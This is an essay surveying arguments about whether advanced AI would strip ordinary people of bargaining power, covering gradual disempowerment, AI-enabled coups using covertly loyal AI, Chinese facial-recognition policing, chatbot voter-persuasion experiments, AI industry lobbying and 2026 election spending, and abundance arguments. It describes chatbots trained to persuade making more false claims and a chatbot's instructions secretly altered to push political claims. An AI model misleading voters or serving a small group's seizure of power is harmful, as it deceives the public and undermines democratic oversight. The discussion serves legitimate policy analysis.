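Foreign aid is one indication of how governments treat people whose votes and work they don't need. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, its main donors gave about 0.33% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024, while its members typically spend around 8% on public pensions. Some of this difference exists because people feel closer to their compatriots than to foreigners, which they would still do if machines took everyone's jobs. But the difference also suggests that governments give little to people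 out of goodwill alone.

Trammell and Ho accept that people may want a stronger guarantee, because a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end the payments. Recipients without leverage could do little more than object.

### Gradual disempowerment

Laine's argument, like Acemoglu and Robinson's, is mostly about rulers who would benefit from ignoring everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if nobody was trying to take it from them. They say that economies, governments and cultures serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and these systems need human work and thought to function. Each time an AI replaces a person, the system depends on people a little less.

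Each step in replacing people with AI can look sensible. A company that lets AI make its investment decisions outperforms one that waits for a manager to approve them. A ministry uses AI to draft laws because AI is faster and makes fewer mistakes. The gains in one area then add to the pressure to replace people in others, as when a company uses some of the money it has saved to lobby against rules that would require it to employ people.

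Kulveit and colleagues apply this argument to culture too. They fear that AI could keep spreading ideas that harm people, because those ideas would no longer need living believers to survive. Without AI to spread it, an ideology that told its followers to stop eating would not last long, because its followers would die.

They also doubt that one institution can make up for the failure of another. If the government replaces people's lost wages, they have an income but depend more on the government, just as it comes to depend less on them.

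Tom Davidson, an AI risk researcher, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a few people gaining control over everyone else is the more likely danger. He argues that capital would still have human owners, and governments could tax any money AIs earned for themselves. The few dozen people who run the leading countries and companies would have AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and so small a group should not find it hard to agree to stop. If AI reliably does what it is meant to do, he thinks everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

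In a later essay, *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit points out that property is only as secure as its enforcement. Formal authority can also be empty. The British king still appoints the prime minister, for example, but he doesn't choose who it will be. However, Parliament fought a civil war against one monarch and replaced another as the monarchy lost its power, which fits Davidson's view that powerful people notice when someone is taking their power away.

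For most people, it may make little difference whether control passes to a few owners or to nobody in particular, since they lose their bargaining power either way. The difference matters more for how they can respond, because they at least know whom to oppose if a few people are in charge.

### Whether voters can still protect themselves

People don't need a job to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal responsibility of AI agents, argues that people who lose other kinds of power can respond through politics, because they will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI. Laine also thinks democracy is the best thing in people's favour, but notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

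Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to decide less. Politicians might use AI forecasts to choose between policies AI had proposed, then leave AI to carry out the one they chose. This need not be bad. Ministers already rely on civil servants who know far more than they do, and Davidson thinks trustworthy AI could govern better than people. But voters would need some way to tell whether the AI was trustworthy.

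Voting also works only if somebody carries out the result. When a parliament raises taxes on the rich, officials have to collect the money, and courts and police have to deal with anyone who refuses to pay. In 1920 German officials decided for themselves that Kapp was not their lawful chancellor. If AI does this work, voters will be safe only as long as it obeys the law rather than whoever controls it.

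### Small groups that seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group might use AI to take over a country. Today, anyone who attempts this needs many other people to help or at least stand aside, and any of them can refuse. AI that did the work of soldiers and officials could remove this obstacle if its makers or commanders had built it to be loyal to them, openly or in secret.

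80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone leading a project that large has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable. Someone with enough AI workers might not have to convince anyone. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but all the evidence for that comes from a time when coups required human help.

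This danger could arise as soon as AI replaced the particular people whose refusal would stop a coup, even if it hadn't replaced most workers. If the rest of the economy still needed workers, they could strike, as the Germans did. A coup would therefore be hardest to reverse after ordinary people had lost their economic leverage.

Human soldiers' freedom to disobey can also help a coup, as it did in 1920 when the commanders of the German army refused to fire on Kapp's rebels. Military AI that reliably obeyed the constitution would have defended the elected government. 80,000 Hours also points out that most powerful people have a selfish reason to prevent a coup, because a rival might carry it out.

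The four arguments differ in which kinds of leverage they expect people to lose:

| Argument | Economic | Military | Political | Ideological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laine on capital after AGI | Strikes lose their force | The state no longer needs soldiers' support | Votes may survive | Human thinkers have less influence |
| Intelligence curse | Employers and states stop investing in people | Rival states put AI before people | Rulers have less reason to share power | Values slowly follow the new incentives |
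| Gradual disempowerment | AI does the work and makes the decisions | AI can prevent revolts | Elections continue but decide less | AI produces most of the culture |
| AI-enabled coups | Workers may keep their leverage at first | Soldiers can no longer refuse | Officials can no longer refuse | Not essential to the argument |

### Whether slow adoption would help

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these arguments assume too much change too soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, since their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into jobs supervising AI, which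 would leave them with a good deal of bargaining power.

The low worldwide use of AI and the lack of widespread job losses support their prediction so far. But their prediction is about the economy as a whole. A government could automate its police or army much faster than a country's businesses could reorganise, especially if it feared that a rival would do so first.

Delay helps people only if they use the time. Davidson thinks a gradual loss of power would be easier to understand and resist than a sudden one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing changes that reinforce each other while saying little about people fighting back. He expects some groups to depend on the AI industry and defend it, and others to organise against it. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising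 than the weavers of the past. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries. The European Union, for example, has stronger worker protections than the United States and may cope better.

Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, had little lasting effect, and the government sent troops against them. American screenwriters did better when they went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how film studios could use AI, but they succeeded because the studios still needed scripts. Both cases suggest that workers should seek protection while their employers still need them, and that they can't count on getting it later.

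### What would count as evidence

If the leverage argument is right, governments will cut benefits and weaken political rights as they come to need people less, even where most people want to keep them. The clearest test would be a democracy that got most of its revenue from AI. If it kept free elections and generous benefits for decades, including through a recession or a war, that would be strong evidence against the argument. If it kept the benefits but stopped holding fair elections, it would resemble a richer Qatar, and the argument would be right that people lose political power but wrong that they lose benefits.

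The current fall in American workers' share of income is weak evidence for either side, because the economy would still stop without them. Researchers would learn more from whether strikes still win concessions in industries that could run without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and other capital, along with how many major company decisions AI makes, how complicated laws become and whether democratic processes still change what governments do. These measures could change for harmless reasons. A company might let AI make thousands of decisions that its owners could easily reverse, so researchers would also need to check whether people can overrule the AI and what they would lose by doing so.

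Evidence about coups is harder to get because they are so rare in mature democracies that several decades without one would prove little. It would be more useful to know whether military AI refuses illegal orders, and whether anyone outside the chain of command can test this.

Trammell and Patel's hope that people will still be able to disrupt things is easier to check. It would gain support if large protests still force concessions from governments that use a lot of AI for policing. Kulveit and colleagues are probably right if such governments can identify the organisers and break up protests before they begin.

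## AI used to watch, persuade and lobby

People can use AI to gain power over others by watching them, changing their minds, or spending money they earn from it on politics. The best evidence on surveillance comes from China, where police have bought facial recognition AI on a huge scale to identify people from camera images. In 2018 one police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

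### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. They counted protests, public demands and threats as unrest. Among almost three million contracts, they found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition.

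A rise of one standard deviation in unrest in a prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, led its security agencies to increase their purchases of facial recognition by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the argument that rulers with AI need fewer people.

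It is harder to tell whether facial recognition reduces unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so places with a lot of it might have more protests than others even if it works well. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm in another city can affect whether people there protest too. The researchers used 18 kinds of weather data to predict unrest in each place, then checked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where the police already had more facial recognition.

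One standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the number of extra incidents that such weather brought by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone did not have this effect. Neither did facial recognition that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects richer or better-run local governments.

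One weakness in the evidence is that police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so a city that buys facial recognition may also recruit more informants. The estimate for facial recognition without cameras is also imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a half. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

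If they are right, local officials gained power over would-be protesters, and the companies that supplied the officials also gained. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a typical company had released about ten more software products, or 49% more, than it otherwise would have. It also became about three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years of unrest at home.

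*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) examined an earlier Chinese police surveillance network that relied less on AI. Counties that received the network arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. This is close to what the leverage argument predicts, since a government that knows who its opponents are has less reason to keep everyone else content.

Beraja and colleagues also cite several studies in which the internet and social media strengthened protest movements. But police can search a national database for a protester's face, and a protester who films an officer usually can't do the same. Language models could widen this gap by scanning millions of private messages for signs of dissent, though there seems to be no study of this as careful as the one on facial recognition.

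### Conversations with voters

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on whether talking to a chatbot changes voters' preferences. Before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,000 people rated Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them. Conversations of about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. AEI, a Washington think tank, notes that this is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections. The effects were larger in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

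According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. If that held for the Trump voters, their 3.9-point change would have shrunk to about 1.3 points. Rating a candidate more warmly also doesn't necessarily change how people vote, and most people who move from 10 to 14 on such a scale will still vote for the other side.

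A campaign would also have to get voters to use its chatbot. Suppose one in twenty of the opponent's supporters agrees to spend six minutes with it. The average shift among all the opponent's supporters is then:

3.9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.2 points

Vargiu and Nai estimate in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point, but campaigns still spend heavily on it because small shifts can decide close races.

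The experiments could overstate or understate how well AI persuades voters. Science Media Centre Spain points out that the participants were volunteers, who may be more willing than most voters to listen to a chatbot. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People who don't know this might be less on their guard.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, covering 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more so. Using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. The most persuasive chatbots persuaded people by supplying a lot of information.

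This is fairly good news for campaigns with little money, which may not need the largest model to compete, but worse news for voters. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, an author of both papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A chatbot that tries to make as many factual claims as possible may run out of true ones.

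A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with ordinary people recruited online, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. The study tested only typed conversations, and a neighbour talking in person may still be more persuasive. But expert persuaders are rare, can talk to only so many people and can refuse to work for a cause they dislike. AI could give the same skill to anyone, for any cause, in a million conversations at once.

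### Rival chatbots and a shared one

The chatbots in these experiments moved Harris supporters towards Trump as well as Trump supporters towards Harris. If two campaigns have equally persuasive chatbots and reach the same number of voters, the effects could roughly cancel out, though voters might end up with more false beliefs.

The effects would not cancel out if one campaign reached many more people. A rich campaign could buy more advertisements inviting voters to chat, even if its poorer rival had the same model. Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that the two sides may not get equally good help. Vargiu and Nai warn that models have better information on some subjects than others, so they can spread errors unevenly even when instructed to be truthful.

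Control of a chatbot that most people already use is different because its users haven't chosen to hear from a campaign, and no rival takes part in the conversation. People come to it for help with recipes, homework and tax forms, and some also ask about politics.

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election and six million of them ask the same chatbot about it. The owner makes its answers slightly favour one candidate, and one user in a hundred switches to her from her opponent. Each of these 60,000 switches takes a vote from him and gives it to her, so her lead grows by 120,000 votes, or 1.2% of the total. Her opponent could build his own chatbot, but he would have to persuade those six million people to use it, and he might never learn that the first one favoured her.

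A slanted chatbot could mislead people without lying, because accurate claims can also mislead by what they leave out, according to an account of the experiments in AIhub (2026). One scientist asked in Scientific American what will happen if someone designs models around an ideology hostile to democracy.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission. Users noticed at once because the answers were so strange. A small bias in answers to political questions would have been much harder to notice.

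There is no good evidence that anyone has decided an election this way. Competition between chatbots would limit the danger if users compared answers, but few do. Regular tests in which outsiders ask each model the same political questions would also help, but they might miss a change to a model's instructions that lasted only the week before an election. The person best placed to gain political influence from persuasive AI may therefore be the owner of a popular assistant, or an official who can give that owner orders, rather than the candidate with the best campaign chatbot.

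### Lobbying in Washington

AI companies also have the ordinary political tools of any rich industry. They pay lobbyists to argue their case to lawmakers and officials, and American law requires them to disclose what they spend. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives these figures for the second quarter of 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
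|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

The totals include lobbying on subjects other than AI, such as Meta's on children's safety online. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

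Fortune (2026) reports that large technology companies' spending on lobbying has nearly doubled since 2020. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

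These are small sums for the companies. Anthropic spent just over $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, which is less than $1 for every $20,000 it raised by selling shares in November. Lovett's point that people have more power when they give up less to use it applies here, since a tenants' association would have to give up nearly everything else to spend as much.

But the amounts don't show what the companies got in return. They tend to lobby hardest when they are in trouble, so high spending can be a sign of weakness. In the second quarter, for example, Anthropic had to withdraw two models, and nobody outside can tell how much its lobbyists did to bring them back. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says the industry got tax breaks for research in 2025 after lobbying for them for years. That is better evidence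 that lobbying worked, though many manufacturers wanted the same tax breaks.

AI companies also disagree about regulation. Spending on the 2026 elections shows that some money supports it. POGO quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for safer AI, as saying that all the money is on the side of no regulation, which is an exaggeration.

### The 2026 elections

Much of the AI industry's spending on the November 2026 US congressional elections went through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

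Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

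Some of the main contests, with figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, were:

| Contest | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
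| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost the general election |

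Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent money to keep him out of Congress, and he lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's side had outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, so money alone didn't decide the race.

White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that win rates are a poor guide to how much money matters. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, advertised that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. AI groups also spent a lot on safe seats. A week before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

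Money for a candidate who is certain to win can't change the result, but it might make her more willing to take a donor's call. Fear of becoming a group's next target can also make lawmakers more receptive. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' influence in Congress comes from this fear, and that the groups' losses have weakened their influence. To find out whether AI companies bought this kind of influence, researchers would have to follow how lawmakers vote on AI bills.

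The losses don't prove that AI money was useless either. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Many Republicans would therefore have lost whoever backed them. Chow also reports that anger about AI data centres helped some Democrats win. On election day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham's opponent in South Carolina had called her "Data Center Darline". Tech Oversight counted 136 races in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and put their cost at about $60 million, though its figures are partly estimates and it supports the cause.

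OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. It may work better in races that voters pay less attention to. At least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats in California's legislature, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). State legislatures matter a great deal to AI companies because states have passed many of the rules that Leading the Future wants Congress to override.

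In 2026 voters could still defeat candidates backed by a lot of AI money. But AI companies and their investors paid for most of the campaigning on both sides, since Public First also depends heavily on an AI company. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, had far less to spend.

### Help for people with less power

Weaker groups can use AI to make legal claims, read documents in other languages, investigate officials and organise. Researchers have measured how well AI performs some of these tasks, but rarely whether it changes who wins.

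Legal help is the best-studied example. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), the law professor Colleen Chien and the lawyer Miriam Kim gave AI tools to people who provide free legal help to poor Americans. About 90% of those who used the tools said they became more productive. If they were right, each office could help more tenants and workers. But Chien and Kim did not test whether clients won more cases, and landlords' lawyers can buy the same tools.

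People who use AI instead of a lawyer take a bigger risk. DoNotPay, an American company, sold what it called a robot lawyer. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. Models have improved greatly since then, but a tenant who loses her home because of a bad legal argument may not get a second chance.

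Machine translation can help a migrant worker read a contract before she signs it, but its quality used to vary a lot between languages. In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), Breena Taira and colleagues found that Google Translate kept the meaning of hospital instructions 94% of the time in Spanish but only 55% of the time in Armenian. Newer models presumably do better, though probably still not equally well in every language.

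AI has also helped citizens watch the powerful. In 2016 a group of Brazilian volunteers built Rosie, a program that looks for suspicious expense claims by members of Congress, such as implausibly expensive meals. The volunteers checked what it found and reported hundreds of claims to the lower house, at very little cost. But Rosie could not force anyone to repay the money, and it worked because Brazil publishes its politicians' expenses, whereas Chinese police can collect pictures of protesters' faces without their permission.

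*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports what is probably the most relevant experiment for organising. Small groups in Britain discussed divisive political questions, and an AI system turned their opinions into a statement that the whole group might support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. A tenants' union could use such a system to agree on a list of demands much faster than in a series of meetings, but whether the landlord accepted them would still depend on what the tenants could do if he refused.

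## Whether great abundance would make unequal power matter less

Some people think abundance would answer the worry about unequal power. If AI makes the world enormously richer, they argue, a tiny share of the total could satisfy almost everything most people want, and the owners of that wealth could give that share away and barely notice. They generalise from cases like a tenants' union, whose members would care much less about whether the landlord gave in if AI had made them rich enough to buy their own homes.

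People who argue that great abundance would make unequal power matter less can accept that one person gains power over others only if someone else loses it. They claim only that the losers would have little to complain about.

### The moon ownership argument

In Silicon Valley, people who fear being left behind talk about a "permanent underclass". *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (格隆, 2026), a Chinese commentary on a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun, says Americans first used the term in the 1960s for factory workers left behind by automation. The phrase now refers to a future in which AI replaces human labour and everyone's position becomes fixed. The rich would use AI to get richer, and everyone else would live on welfare. Sun found that people in the industry were gloomy about jobs in private but optimistic once she turned on her microphone.

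In his January 2026 essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander mocks this fear. He thinks AI will probably lead either to human extinction or to almost unlimited plenty, with only a small chance that a few oligarchs capture everything. Even then, he tells his well-off readers, they will be fine. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander says that at worst they will own a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

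Alexander restated the argument more soberly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, someone with $25,000 in shares now will have $2.5 million. People with no savings could live as well as they do today if others gave up 1% of their wealth, or 0.0001% after millionfold growth. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

The first calculation works only if ordinary shares grow as fast as the economy. Alexander accepts that people who lose their jobs early may suffer badly before the growth arrives, possibly for longer than their savings last. He also calls coups and rule by a tiny group serious concerns, though he says they have more to do with democracy, freedom and inequality than with whether his readers will be poor. Citing the moon to dismiss the worry about power goes further than he does.

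### How small a share would be enough

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) calculated how large the world's output would have to be for 5% of it to pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. Paying 7.6 billion people would cost about $300 trillion, so the world would have to produce about $6,000 trillion. That is 50 to 75 times its output in 2017, depending on how one compares prices between countries, or roughly six doublings. By their figures, the ten richest Americans already gave away a larger percentage, about 10%.

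Laine assumes much less generosity in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Suppose only the United States grows rich from AI, its government gives foreigners nothing, and its billionaires give them 1% of their wealth. Once those fortunes had doubled 16 times, the 1% would be enough to give every person on Earth $500,000.

With that much wealth, it hardly matters how generous people are, as long as they are at least slightly generous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people who like meat and only a little about animals. While the country is poor, she allows factory farms because they make meat cheap. Once it is rich enough, she discourages them because even her slight concern for animals now outweighs the cost. Similarly, whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1% or 10% of its income may matter little to the world's poor.

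But the average amount people receive can be above zero even if many receive nothing. Owners who gave 1% of their wealth only to compatriots, or only to people who shared their religion, would look generous in the statistics while everyone else got nothing.

### Drexler's Paretotopia

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The engineer Eric Drexler uses the word "Paretotopia" for futures in which all sides gain a great deal. His *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) describes a future in which billionaires build starships and the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

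Drexler measures how much people value wealth by its logarithm, so every doubling counts the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold and a woman's share of it halves. She is then 500 times richer, and her gain is:

ln 1,000 − ln 2 ≈ 6.9 − 0.7 = 6.2

Halving her share removes only a tenth of the benefit the growth would have brought her. Even if her share fell to a hundredth of what it was, she would be ten times richer than today.

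The same arithmetic affects how hard people will fight over shares. Suppose two countries each have half of the world's resources, and one considers trying to grab 90% of a larger total. If it fails, it ends up no richer than it is now.

| | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's gain from an equal split | 0.41 | 6.91 |
| Gain to a country that grabs 90% | 0.99 | 7.50 |
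| Change for the other country | −1.20 | 5.30 |
| Highest risk of failure at which grabbing pays | 59% | 8% |

With slow growth, the country should try to take 90% even if it will probably fail. With thousandfold growth, it should settle for half unless it is at least 92% sure of success, because it has much more to lose.

This is a good argument for peace between rivals who can hurt each other. It is much weaker between a government with a robot army and citizens who cannot resist it. Such a government might put its risk of failure at 1%, and grabbing is then the better choice in both columns. So abundance encourages fair division mainly where power is already roughly equal.

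In a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that "the value placed on power over others remains problematic". He hopes that better defences will let people with few resources live safely beside people with many, but he leaves the details for further work.

### What the logarithm leaves out

Two women might each become 500 times richer than they are today. The first owns her wealth, votes, and can take the government to court. The second gets a monthly payment from a ruler who can stop it, search her home and change the law whenever he likes. The formula gives both 6.2 because it counts only how much they have.

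The formula can also cover the risk that the payments stop. If the ruler cut the second woman off with a thousandth of what she has today, the change would be ln (1 ÷ 1,000), or −6.9, which is larger than everything she gained. The loss grows without limit as her income approaches zero, so even a small chance of destitution looks terrible. People don't treat every small risk as infinitely bad, since they are willing to cross roads. But anyone who uses the formula to show that halving her share hardly matters has to accept that it also makes the reliability of the payments matter enormously.

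### Gifts that can stop

If the owners had a 1% chance each year of ending their payments for good, the payments would have a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). The owners could also keep paying but attach conditions. Whoever set the payments could halve them for people who criticised the government, and recipients with no wages to fall back on would have to be careful about what they said.

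Support guaranteed by law is more secure than support that depends on the giver's goodwill. Like Trammell and Ho, Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, points to the support that countries already give people who don't work, and argues that more productive technology makes it easier to provide. The editor who introduced the essay added that whether societies will provide it is "another matter entirely".

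*Liberalism Forever* (2026) gives a historical reason to expect that liberal institutions, such as property rights and democracy, will steer countries away from the worst outcomes of advanced AI. Marx saw real trends in early industrial capitalism, including pressure on wages and the concentration of power, but wrongly concluded that they would end in crisis. Wages are now far higher than in his day, inequality is lower, and more people share political power. The essay credits liberal institutions for these improvements.

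Marx's failure is a warning against assuming that a trend will continue until it ends in disaster. But liberal institutions spread power when employers and armies needed huge numbers of people, and full automation would end that need. Alexander was less confident in an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He thought there might be less redistribution after AI than there is now, though even a little might let the poor "live like kings". He also quoted Laine's description of the best case, a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

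### People who want to be obeyed

Great abundance would make it easier for the very rich to act on slight cruelty as well as slight generosity. Suppose the owners of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's world economy spend 0.05% of its output on charity and another 0.05% on making other people obey them. Each budget would equal half of the world's current output.

Abundance gives some protection, since people with a secure income can turn down a rich person's offers. To make them obey, the rich person would need force or control of that income. Bostrom and colleagues share the worry that automated security could let a regime rule without public support. Such a regime could give everyone $40,000 a year and still dictate whom they marry.

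### The dispute over *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes how the United States and China might agree to develop AI slowly and safely. The group, which forecasts the effects of AI, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says powerful AI would create "a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". In the scenario, a yearly payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

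In the epilogue, people receive claims on resources in space, which they can sell for things on Earth. People who are already rich buy up the claims and end up owning whole galaxies. This creates a permanent lower class, though its members are rich by today's standards. Alexander says the group kept the galaxy auctions out of the main text because they might put off policymakers in Washington.

Critics accepted that this would be a better future than most but objected to calling it good enough. They gave several reasons:

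- Mansions bring less and less extra pleasure, but years of life may not. If people could live for as long as their energy lasted, the owner of 1,000 galaxies might live 1,000 times as long as the owner of one.
- People who expect their share to be fixed for ever have a reason to grab all they can now, and to fight safety rules that might delay their payday.
- The lower class is a result of letting people sell their claims, which governments could forbid, as they forbid people to sell their organs.

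In a discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one reader doubted that many people would sell their claims, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. Divided among ten billion people, that is at least 100 million stars each, and someone who sold 99.9% of her claim would still have at least 100,000.

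Russia's experience suggests that people might sell anyway. In the early 1990s the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers ended up controlling much of the country's industry. Those sellers were short of money, which people with $1.6 million a year would not be. But people selling a galaxy would have less idea what it was worth, because a galaxy is much harder to value than a steelworks.

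Alexander answers people who mind having less than their neighbours much as Freiman did, by saying that wealth is only one kind of status. Someone who helps the world through the arrival of AI may be remembered long after the owner of "a 20% bigger moon" is forgotten. This is a sensible attitude to envy, but being admired doesn't give people a say in the laws they live under.

### Who would protect the moons

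A moon is worth owning only if somebody stops other people from taking it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from *AI 2040* for enforcing property rights in space. Every spacecraft leaving the solar system would carry an AI to prevent crimes on the spot, because if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. To prevent these crimes, the AI would have to be stronger than everyone in the colony it guarded.

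Forethought, a research group, admits that a fault shared by all these guards could be catastrophic and that a bad set of rules might become permanent. It would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. So even if abundance gave everyone a moon, each owner would still depend on whoever wrote the code and could change it.

A country could use a temporary lead in AI to seize resources in the solar system that nobody owns yet, which could make its lead permanent. *How to make the future better* gives this as one reason why rules for space matter.

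The owners may not be safe either. Fernando Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that states respect property largely because people who fear losing their wealth won't work hard to create it. An obedient AI would keep working after the government seized it, so the government would lose this reason to leave the owners alone. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly asks in *Dos Capital* why anyone would respect property rights for ever and on the scale of galaxies.

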